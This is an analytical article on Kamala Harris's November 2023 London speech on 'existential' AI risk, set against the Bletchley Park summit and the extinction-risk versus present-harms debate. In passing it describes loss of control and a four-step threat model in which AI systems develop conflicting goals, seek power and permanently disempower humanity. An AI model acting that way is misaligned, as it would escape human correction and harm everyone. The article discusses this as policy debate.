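# Kamala Harris's November 2023 London speech on "existential" AI threats

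## The summit, the speaker and the dispute over which AI risks matter

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the US Embassy in London, the same day Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. She argued that AI was already doing harm that is existential for the people who suffer it, and that AI safety has to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. People still discuss the speech because researchers and governments have not agreed on which of those harms AI safety should cover.

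In the technical sense, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Harris used the word "existential" differently, for disasters in a single person's life. She also announced seven initiatives that day, including an American AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models. The law firm Akin Gump listed the initiatives in *Vice President Kamala Harris Announces Several Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2023).

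### From the extinction statement to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It carried weight because of who signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models. No leader of Meta signed the statement.

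Rishi Sunak, then British Prime Minister, accepted that there were concerns about an "existential risk", according to STV News's *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the experts' warning of the week before. Sunak also said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023).

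The announcement came eight days after the statement and drew on it, but the statement alone probably did not produce a summit in that time. Sunak had already received the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May, and had discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima that month. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British summit to April 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London on a different subject, the ethical deployment of AI. That committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligent machines.

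### What the summit covered

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), first published on 26 September, set frontier AI as the summit's subject, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones then available. Within that subject, the government chose two areas, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks. Loss of control is when an advanced system acts against human intentions in ways people cannot correct.

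The summit's scope included existential risk but was not limited to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats the two areas as pathways to existential risk, and critics of the summit read the agenda in much the same way. But the government's document does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", and the worst result of misuse it mentions is "significant harm, including the loss of life". A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen might kill thousands of people and still leave humanity's long-term future intact.

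Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation fell outside the two areas. Officials wrote that they did not intend to minimise these risks, but that existing processes were best placed to deal with them and the summit should not duplicate that work. They were referring to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and each country's domestic policy, which in Britain meant the government's white paper on AI regulation.

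This division-of-labour argument depends on the work being done elsewhere, and in Britain the case looked weak. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Other critics objected to the term "frontier AI" itself, which, according to the magazine, comes from an OpenAI white paper of July 2023. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation.

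The document defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether these are physical, psychological or economic, and whether they fall on individuals, groups, nations or the world. Harris could have accepted that definition, but the government chose a narrower set of risks to discuss over two days with about 100 participants.

By mid-October the UK government had made some room for the omitted subjects. Its programme of 16 October, *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), lists four roundtables on risks. Three cover misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth, on integrating frontier AI into society, covers election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality. The government's press release of 25 October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, confirmed those discussions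 but kept the focus on misuse and loss of control.

That was one of eight roundtables on the first day, four of which were on what companies, governments and scientists should do. It was still about frontier models, so the older, simpler software already used in decisions on loans and benefits had no obvious place in it.

Sunak struck a similar balance in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (26 October 2023). He quoted the extinction statement, then told listeners that this was not a risk to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be "incredibly serious". He also announced a British AI safety institute, to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers.

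### The two camps

The argument over the summit's scope drew on an older dispute. On one side is an extinction-risk camp of researchers, advocates and officials who give priority to catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Its members need not think extinction is likely. They argue that the loss would be total and irreversible, so even a modest chance of it justifies work now, before anyone builds a system that could cause it.

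*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* sets out one common version of the worry in four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of these develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of those seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity ends up permanently disempowered. Each step is open to dispute, but people who find all four plausible and think they might happen soon will see a summit on loss of control as overdue. *Taking control* (2023), a paper from this camp, called the summit's focus "crucial" and cited experts who thought extreme dangers plausible within two to five years. It said the outcome would be "insufficient" if governments endorsed voluntary measures and left extinction unaddressed.

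Members of this camp differ on how to talk about harms that have already happened. The Center for AI Safety's release calls addressing them crucial and also asks for foresight. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied more bluntly that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes that remark as evidence that the camp weighs harms wrongly, because by that reasoning a harm to one group can never be grave enough to come first.

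The present-harms camp consists of researchers, civil-rights groups, unions and consumer groups who give priority to harms already occurring. They point out that these harms have victims who can be found and interviewed, often fall on people with little power to object, and result from decisions by companies and public bodies that the law can address. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, hosts a short statement of this view, written in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms "are real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

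Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name the main complaint on each side. The "Distraction Argument" is that money, talent and attention are finite, and that talk of unlikely catastrophes draws them away from harms people are suffering now. The opposing "Scoping Argument" is that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to implement.

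Many people held both concerns. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, belonged to a working group which agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. When the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responded that responsible governance has to deal with both. The position Harris named "full spectrum" was therefore already circulating before her speech.

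In published research, the two sides mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and 32 papers as openly confrontational. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

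Silva found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. That gap partly reflects Silva's classification, which defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. The definition affects the growth figures less, and they help explain why those who prioritize present harms feel they are losing influence.

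### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British bodies organised the letter: the Trades Union Congress, which brings together 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation. The signatories named in the TUC's release include Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

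Critics of the summit objected first to the guest list. They wrote that the workers and communities most affected by AI "have been marginalised by the Summit", while the companies that build frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They also objected to the summit's focus on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They pointed instead to people being sacked by algorithm, profiled by postcode when applying for a loan, or subjected to biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias.

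The signatories did not deny that future risks exist, but they argued that dealing with present harms first would lay the foundations for managing later ones. Those focused on extinction risk would dispute that order.

In answer to the complaint, the government could point to four official events before the summit and to consultation well beyond the 100 seats. The letter also doesn't mention the roundtable on bias and elections, although the programme had been public for two weeks. But that roundtable was only one of eight sessions, which does little to rebut the charge that the summit was "overly focused", and the government's own consultation had produced a milder version of the same criticism. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), the record of one of the four events, warns that emphasising speculative long-term risks might undermine public confidence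 that anyone was dealing with present ones.

### Harris's role and Biden's executive order

Harris came to London as the administration's most prominent voice on AI after Biden, though she had no formal title for the role. Chakravorti, in *If Kamala Harris was the czar of anything it would be AI*, writes that she had broad authority to coordinate agencies on AI. FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* credits her with leading the effort to get voluntary safety commitments from technology companies.

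In May 2023 Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Afterwards she told the companies that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products (Harris, 2023, *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*). She connected this to her earlier work as attorney general of California, when she set up a privacy unit and pursued online harassment, and as a senator, when she worked on the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

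In July, Harris invited consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders to a meeting. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) says they told her about older people targeted by AI-enabled scams, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers whose automated trackers pushed them to skip breaks. The guests included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, which signed the open letter in October. Harris had therefore been hearing the case for addressing present harms, partly from organisations that signed the letter, for months before the summit.

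Her emphasis may have shifted since. In Seoul in October 2026, after leaving office, she urged action on cyber threats, AI weapons and loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). These risks are close to the Bletchley agenda, but one news summary is weak evidence that she changed her mind.

On 30 October 2023, the day the open letter came out, Harris introduced Biden at the White House, where he signed an executive order on AI that covered both kinds of risk. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), companies training a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government. They also had to share the results of their red-team tests,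 in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Federal agencies were to write testing standards, address chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers, patients, students and workers. Landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors would get guidance on keeping algorithms from worsening discrimination. The administration would develop best practices for AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing, and the health department would collect reports of unsafe uses of AI in care. The Commerce Department would write guidance on labelling AI-generated content to help prevent fraud. The remaining parts covered competition, skilled immigration, work with other countries and the government's own use of AI.

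The order was stricter about the most powerful models than about discrimination and work. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents use in emergencies, to impose a duty on private companies developing those models. The order addressed discrimination and work mostly through guidance, training, studies and best practices. Even the duty on companies was less strict than Biden made it sound at the signing. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before releasing them, but the fact sheet describes duties to notify and to share test results and mentions no power to block a release.

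## What Harris said: the text of the speech

Harris spoke from 1:43 to 1:59 p.m. on 1 November, according to the White House transcript. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, describes about 250 guests at the US Embassy, American flags on both sides of the stage, and a blue screen reading "Artificial Intelligence: In Service of Public Interest". A pool report contains notes that one reporter travelling with an official files for the whole press corps. The guests came from companies, civil society, universities and international partners, and included former British prime minister Theresa May.

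Most of the speech is about policy, including the new initiatives and the case for legislation. The passage that people still quote runs from 1:58 to 4:39 in the Forbes video *Kamala Harris Delivers Major Policy Remarks On Artificial Intelligence*, under three minutes of nearly sixteen. Harris used the word "existential" six times, all in that passage, once for threats to humanity and five times for harms she said were already happening.

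### The passage step by step

Harris began with what AI might do for medicine, farming and the climate, then turned to its potential for "profound harm". Her examples were cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". The stenographer marked a pause there, the only one in the transcript. Harris then said these threats are "without question" profound and "demand global action".

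"But let us be ..." she went on. There are "additional threats that also demand our action". These are causing harm now, and "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples, each as a question:

- An algorithm's mistake costs an older man his health insurance. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, which are fake images made with AI. Is that not existential for her?
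- A young father goes to prison wrongly because of "biased AI facial recognition". Is that not existential for his family?
- So much misinformation and disinformation is made or spread with AI that people can no longer tell what is true. Is that not existential for democracy?

Harris said that AI safety must take in "the full spectrum of AI risk", which she described as threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and "our most vulnerable populations". She said all of these dangers must be managed for AI to be "truly safe".

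The definition sorts risks by who gets hurt. It has no threshold for how bad or likely a harm must be, and no guidance on what to do first when money or attention is limited. That makes it easy to agree with. A researcher who works only on engineered pandemics and a lawyer who works only on benefits algorithms could both accept it and still disagree about how to divide the budget.

Harris introduced the definition with "accordingly", as though it followed from the four questions, but it doesn't really depend on them. Someone who thinks it wrong to call a lost health plan existential can still hold that AI safety should cover it because it is a serious harm. There is a real dispute over whether Harris stretched the word "existential" too far, but it therefore has little effect on her definition of safety.

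### Shifts in the wording

Harris introduced the present harms as threats that "feel" existential, a claim about people's experience that is hard to dispute. In her questions she dropped "feel" and asked "is that not existential", which is about what the harms are. Every question still ended with "for" somebody. Strictly, she never called a lost health plan existential without saying for whom, and even then she put it as a question. Bilbassy-Charters reported that a White House official, briefing reporters before the speech, made the weaker claim that present harms "can feel existential to individuals".

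The victims change as well. In the first two cases, the harm is existential for the senior and the woman themselves. In the third, the father goes to prison, but Harris asked about his family. The fourth has no individual victim. It concerns democracy, an institution that can end, so "existential" is closer to its technical sense there. The fourth case is also the hardest to check, because it describes the condition of whole societies rather than events that a court file or a medical record might confirm. Harris nevertheless put it in the present tense, like the other three.

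The four examples also have different causes. The senior and the father suffer because an organisation relied on software that got something wrong, while the woman and the voters suffer because somebody deliberately used AI against them, which is misuse in the same sense as a cyberattack. So Harris's "additional" threats differ from the ones she called threats to humanity mainly in their size and in already being here.

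Both of Harris's catastrophic examples, hacking and bioweapons, involve people misusing AI. She did not mention loss of control, which was the other half of the summit's agenda and is the central worry for much of the extinction-risk camp. She came closest when she mentioned safety tests for AI models and legal review of military AI, but she did not mention a system acting against its operators in either place. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 she was calling loss of control an existential danger too.

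The scale of her catastrophic examples is also unclear. She described bioweapons as endangering "millions" of lives and, in the same sentence, humanity's existence. An attack that killed ten million people would be one of the worst events in history, but with about eight billion people alive in 2023, roughly 799 of every 800 would have survived it. One could argue that a weapon able to kill millions, or its aftermath, might kill everyone, but Harris didn't. She was therefore already using "existential" loosely before she applied it to a single person's life. The official's briefing was similarly loose, describing cyberattacks and bioweapons as "catastrophic threats" that people often call existential.

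### The excerpts released beforehand

At 1:11 p.m., about half an hour before Harris began, Bilbassy-Charters sent the press corps excerpts from the speech "as prepared". The excerpts are close to what Harris said, but a few words in the key passage differ.

| Prepared | Delivered |
|---|---|
| "because they could endanger" | "because, of course, they could endanger" |
| "to define AI safety we must consider" | "to define AI safety, I offer that we must consider" |
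| "threats to humanity as a whole, threats to individuals" | "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals" |
| "To make sure AI is safe" | "to make sure that AI is truly safe" |

"I offer that" is the most interesting change, because it turns a declaration into a proposal. The White House's summary from the same day, *ICYMI*, omits the phrase and says that she "defined AI safety". Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written as she was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, quotes the definition without "I offer that".

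"Truly" has the opposite effect, since it implies that AI could pass a narrower test of safety and still not be safe. "As well as" splits a list of equal items into two parts, with humanity in one and everybody else in the other. An aide may have made these changes late, or Harris may have made them at the podium, and they are too small to support a strong conclusion.

The excerpts have an ellipsis in place of the four questions, so nobody can use the excerpts to check whether Harris changed the questions. A journalist writing from the excerpts alone would have had "feel existential" and the definition, but not the questions that made the speech memorable.

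The recording supports the official wording of the key passage. The Forbes transcript of that passage has small errors, such as "myths and disinformation" for "mis- and disinformation". A later error in the transcript reverses her meaning by changing "some technology companies" in the official text to "non-technology companies" in a statement about companies that put profit first.

### What she added on 2 November

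Harris went to Bletchley Park the next day and spoke to reporters after the sessions. *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023) records what she told them. She said the American role in the meetings had been to "require" some appreciation of "the full spectrum of risks". She then explained her point about existential threats, saying that people should define them "not only by what they may be but who they may harm". The definition, she said, "may differ depending on who is involved and how it rolls out".

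This goes further than the embassy speech, where she had defined AI safety and applied the word "existential" to some new cases. Now she made the meaning of "existential threat" itself depend on the victim. The words "not only" keep the usual meaning alongside the new one, but she did not say how grave a harm must be to its victim before it counts as existential.

Harris softened her language on disinformation when a reporter reminded her that she had called it an existential threat to democracy. She replied that it was "one of the greatest threats to democracy" and that AI made false material much harder to recognise. Her example was Russia's interference in the 2016 election, which shows that disinformation worried her long before the AI boom but isn't an example of harm done by AI.

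Other accounts described the "full spectrum" more narrowly. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, relays an official's preview of what Harris would tell the other leaders. It lists "threats to individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy" but omits threats to humanity. Bilbassy-Charters's hurried highlights of the speech itself omit them too. Anyone who saw the phrase only in these accounts would reasonably take it to mean present harms.

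### Two common misreports

Many accounts say that Harris gave the speech at the summit. Nover, in *What Kamala Harris means for AI*, writes that the administration sent her to the summit at Bletchley Park and then quotes the embassy speech as "her remarks there". A teaser in Powell's *US Pushes for Global Protections for Threats Posed by AI* (2023), a television script from the day of the speech, puts her "at London summit". The mistake is easy to make. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) correctly places the speech at the embassy, but its photo caption mentions the first day of the summit and London together.

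Harris spoke in London on Wednesday, about 50 miles from the summit at Bletchley Park, and told her audience that she would join the summit "tomorrow". Her office had announced the two events separately the week before, in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023). Chan and Lawless (2023) reported from Bletchley Park, in *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, that delegates from 28 nations, including the United States, agreed that Wednesday to work together on potentially "catastrophic" risks.

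Harris then took part in two sessions of the summit on 2 November. Green reported that she sat to Sunak's right at the first and was silent while the press could watch. The rest of that session and all of the second were closed, so what she told the other leaders is known only from the official's preview and her own account afterwards, not from the embassy speech.

Harris was also misreported as dismissing extinction risk, though her critics have some grounds for the claim. She spent about 47 seconds on threats to humanity and 76 on present harms. After the definition, she never mentioned cyberattacks or bioweapons again, but she returned to deepfakes, privacy and algorithmic discrimination as "predictable threats" her administration was addressing. Someone who fears the death of everyone may well feel mocked when one man's insurance problem is also called "existential".

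The text doesn't support the claim that Harris "dismissed" existential threats. She said that they could endanger humanity's existence, called for global action on them, and listed threats to humanity first in her definition of AI safety. She introduced present harms with the words "additional" and "also", and never said "instead" or that they matter more. Some of the measures she described, such as sharing safety test results with the government and keeping models from "bad actors", would also help against catastrophic misuse. She did give existential threats less time, and the complaint that she covered only threats from misuse is accurate.

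Transformer makes a smaller mistake in the opposite direction. Its article correctly says that she acknowledged the risk, but its subheading adds that she called for legislation "to tackle those risks". Harris asked for legislation that "strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation", just after complaining about companies that put profit ahead of customers, communities and democracy. Her definition of AI safety includes threats to humanity, so such a law might address them, but she didn't ask for one aimed at them in particular.

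### Meaning and motive

Harris's wording makes clear that she was asking people to accept a wider definition of AI safety that still included threats to humanity. Her reasons are much less clear, because the same text would fit several explanations. The forty-seven seconds she spent on extinction could have been politeness to the host of a summit about frontier AI, or all that a short speech to a general audience had room for. They could also reflect real doubt that the risk is large.

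The speech does not mention loss of control, but this is weak evidence that Harris found the idea far-fetched. Biden's order of two days earlier covered both of her catastrophic examples, so a speechwriter working from it could have written the same paragraph whatever Harris believed. At Bletchley the next morning, she did not answer when a reporter shouted a question about whether AI would "exterminate us". That is even weaker evidence, because she had just answered another shouted question, about whether the summit would make a difference, and was on her way in to meet the Prime Minister.

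## Was the speech a deliberate counter to the British summit?

The speech doesn't make Harris's reasons clear, but her aides told reporters anonymously that she had come to Britain to argue for a wider view of AI risk than many people in the debate were taking. The accusation that Washington also wanted to upstage Sunak is harder to support. Another possibility is that Harris mostly repeated in London what she had been telling American audiences since the spring.

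### The White House briefing

The best evidence is a briefing that Harris's office sent to the travelling press at 1:16 p.m. on 1 November, about half an hour before she spoke. Bilbassy-Charters passed it on, attributing it to "a White House official". The official listed three goals for the speech: to define AI safety and urge other countries to deal with the full spectrum of risk, to set out the administration's vision for AI, and to present American measures as a model for the world.

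The official wrote that many people in the debate believed governments and companies should have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The United States agreed these risks were profound, but Harris was "using her time in the United Kingdom" to argue for action on other harms as well, including bias, discrimination and disinformation.

The official added that Harris "has often asked: existential to whom?" and listed similar questions that she thought should guide AI policy, including whose biases go into the code, who benefits from fast adoption, who suffers most, and "who has been at the table". The last question resembles the complaint about the summit's guest list in the open letter of 30 October.

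The briefing does not name Sunak, his government or the summit. "Many voices" could just as well mean the heads of AI companies or the scientists who signed the extinction statement. Still, Harris made the trip for the summit, so the remark about her time in the United Kingdom very likely refers to it.

The official worked for Harris and so was close to the decision, but also had an interest in making her look like a leader on the subject. That interest doesn't explain why the official brought up a disagreement, since describing the speech as American support for the summit would have been easy and more polite to an ally. The briefing is therefore more believable on this point than a similar claim from one of Harris's critics would be.

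Her office had also settled on the message at least a day earlier. On 31 October, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) quoted the same words from a White House official, so British officials could have read her argument the day before the speech.

Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt reported much the same thing for Politico on the day of the speech, in a story reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024). They wrote that White House officials tried to be diplomatic but made clear that Harris had included present harms intentionally. One official told them there were "certain issues that we believe the entire global community should work on together".

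The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that had organised a letter thanking Harris for highlighting present harms, reprinted the story in July 2024 to support her presidential campaign. The reporting is still Politico's, but the story's livelier phrases, such as "a gentle rebuke to Sunak's summit", are the reporters' judgement, not something an official told them.

The speech itself adds little evidence. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) mentioned the summit once, near the start, and then said that she would "speak more broadly" that day about the principles behind American policy. She may have been hinting that the summit was too narrow, or just introducing her subject.

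### The British reply

Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, denied that it neglected near-term risks. He told reporters at Bletchley Park that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He said companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, and that the risks from those models were near-term.

Clifford had a point about timing, because if a company is already training a dangerous model, the danger is not far off, and "long-term" was a poor label for much of what the summit discussed. But Harris's argument was more about which harms count and who suffers them than about dates. A landlord's screening software can discriminate against tenants whether or not anyone trains a more powerful model, and Clifford gave no reason in his answer to leave that software off the agenda.

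The British government had a better answer, which was that other forums were already dealing with such harms. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told The Washington Post that Sunak had chosen to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work elsewhere, for example in the G7. ITPro Today also ran the article, as *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

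"Existential risk" is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the British government's introduction to the summit had avoided the term. If White did put it that way, Harris's staff were not caricaturing the summit when they associated it with existential threats, because a British official was describing it to American journalists in the same terms.

### At Bletchley Park

Harris's staff planned for her to take the argument into the summit. She was the last leader to arrive, at 11:54 a.m. on 2 November, and stood front and centre in the group photograph. Green reported an official's preview of her two sessions.

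In the first session, with other leaders, Harris was to call for coordinated action in several areas, including telling authentic government content apart from AI fakes and stopping lenders, doctors and landlords from using discriminatory algorithms. In the second, company executives and civil-society representatives would join the leaders. She was to tell the companies to put customers, communities and democracy ahead of profit, and to say that nobody should sideline workers, civil-rights advocates and affected communities when discussing the future of AI.

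The preview shows only what Harris planned to say, but the plan was ambitious for a summit about frontier AI. She planned to ask heads of government to act together on landlords' algorithms, an issue the hosts had mostly left to other bodies.

Harris told reporters afterwards that part of the American role had been "to require" attention to the full spectrum. "Require" was a strong word for a guest to use about her host's meeting, especially as she had just praised Sunak's "great leadership". The remark is also the most direct on-the-record evidence from Harris herself that she had wanted to change the conversation.

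She was vaguer about whether it had worked. When a reporter asked if other leaders now understood the full spectrum better, she replied that the American voice had been "significant" and then talked about civil society. Green's summary for the press corps, that Harris thought the message was well received, is a little more definite than her answer. She later said that disinformation was one of the biggest concerns of most leaders, which suggests she met little resistance on that subject at least.

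Between the sessions, Harris also spent about 20 minutes with António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, mainly discussing humanitarian aid to Gaza. Officials told Green that this meeting had been a "priority" as she prepared for the summit. Most of the questions reporters asked her afterwards were also about Gaza and Israel.

Harris's office had also tried to influence who attended by helping to make sure that civil-society leaders were invited, according to the Post. The newspaper relied on one anonymous person familiar with the effort, who may have wanted to give Harris credit. But the account fits Harris's statement to reporters on 2 November that an equal voice for civil society had been a priority for the United States. The Post expected the attendees to include the AI researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, a former Biden official.

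Helping to fill seats at the summit makes more sense as an attempt to shift the discussion from inside than as an attempt to make the summit fail. The briefing supports this reading, since the official wrote that Harris believed "we can and must address both categories of harm". Harris did mean to challenge the summit's idea of AI risk by getting other governments to give present harms more weight, but nothing her aides told reporters suggests that she wanted them to drop catastrophic risk.

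### What Harris had been saying since May

Harris had raised most of her concerns before Sunak announced the summit. On 4 May 2023, after meeting the heads of four AI companies, she warned that AI could make people less safe, weaken their civil rights and privacy, and damage their trust in democracy. That was nearly four weeks before the extinction statement and nearly five before Sunak's announcement, so her warning can't have been a response to either.

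Her 12 July meeting with consumer, labour and civil-rights groups shows the same concerns in more detail. Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, listed ten guests, including the heads of AARP (which represents older Americans), the National Fair Housing Alliance, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (which campaigns against sharing intimate images without consent).

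Harris opened the meeting with about eight minutes of remarks on topics including racial bias and disinformation. According to TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), she said the government should be "cognizant of and intentional about" particularly vulnerable groups and should consider AI's effect on the justice system. In London, her definition of AI safety ended with threats to "our most vulnerable populations".

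One guest, Alexandra Reeve Givens, runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington. In *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights*, Givens (2023) warned Harris that attention to generative AI, or to the long-term risks of highly capable models, could distract from the ways AI was already affecting Americans. She asked the administration to keep up its momentum on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too".

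Harris made nearly the same argument in London, including that the government should do both. Givens also said that a strong federal policy on the government's own use of AI would set "a worldwide model". Harris said in her speech that she intended American domestic policies, including new rules for government AI, to serve as a model for global policy.

Harris may not have got the argument from Givens, since the two women probably agreed already. Givens told Harris that it was a "false choice" to set protection against innovation, and Harris used the same phrase that day and again in London. But the White House briefing that Gaynor passed on already contained the phrase and referred to "tomorrow's meeting", so officials had apparently written it before Givens spoke. This suggests that the influence didn't run only from Givens to Harris, although Axios' *Harris tech advisers to watch* (2024)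 describes Givens as a "go-between of sorts" between the government and civil-society groups, and the Post expected her at Bletchley too.

Givens said afterwards, in CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI*, that fraud, deepfakes and automated decisions on benefits were clearly priorities for Harris. Givens heads an advocacy group and Harris had just invited her in, so she had reasons to speak well of the vice president. But she also told CyberScoop that the White House gave no immediate feedback when attendees raised the use of AI by the police. By November Harris was talking about a father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, so her position on policing may have changed.

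In her four questions in November, Harris also used none of the examples from July, which were about scams, biased hiring and workplace trackers. She barely mentioned work, although Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO had discussed it at length in July. The one exception was a mention of workers' rights in a passage about charitable funding.

Her staff may have picked the new examples to suit the word "existential". Prison or the loss of health insurance can ruin a life, which is harder to say of a missed job interview.

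She also reused part of her White House remarks of 30 October. In that passage, quoted by Fox News (2023), she recalled how she and Biden had brought experts together "before generative A.I. captured global attention" to address "predictable threats". Two days later she repeated it in London almost word for word, changing civil-rights "leaders" to "activists". Her point that existing laws already apply to AI companies was not new either. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, had told TheGrio in July that many of the things the administration worried about were already illegal.

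Harris's office presented the trip as a continuation of her earlier work. Her press secretary, Allen, wrote in the 26 October announcement that Harris would "continue to advocate" for human, civil, labour, consumer and privacy rights. After the speech, the White House release *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future*, archived by The American Presidency Project, connected it to her meetings in May and July.

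The people around her had similar interests. Ami Fields-Meyer, a senior policy adviser to Harris until the spring of 2024, worked on civil liberties, deepfakes and consumer protection, according to Axios. In his essay *Tech Policy that (Actually) Serves the People*, he later called for technology policy that begins with "the needs of ordinary people". The essay does not mention the London speech, so it helps explain where her emphasis came from but not why she chose that week to press it abroad.

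Harris seems to have used new vocabulary in London. Gaynor, TheGrio and CyberScoop do not report her using the word "existential" or defining AI safety at the July meeting. She may well have asked "existential to whom?" in private, as the official claimed. But the summit gave her a reason to say it in public, because its subject was AI safety and many people associated it with existential risk.

The speech's concerns and policies therefore mainly continued Harris's domestic position. It was no less a challenge to the summit, because she and her staff recast that position as an argument about what "AI safety" and "existential" should mean, for an audience that cared about those words.

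### Did Washington want to upstage Sunak?

This suspicion rests mostly on timing. Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit opened. On the opening day at Bletchley Park, Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced an American AI safety institute, less than a week after Sunak had promised a British one. The same afternoon, Harris announced the institute again in London, along with the other initiatives.

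Several officials told Politico that Harris had pushed the administration to give her announcements to make and a finished executive order to promote. One recalled her asking in June for a timeline so that the order would be ready "as fast as possible". Her aides often say that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips.

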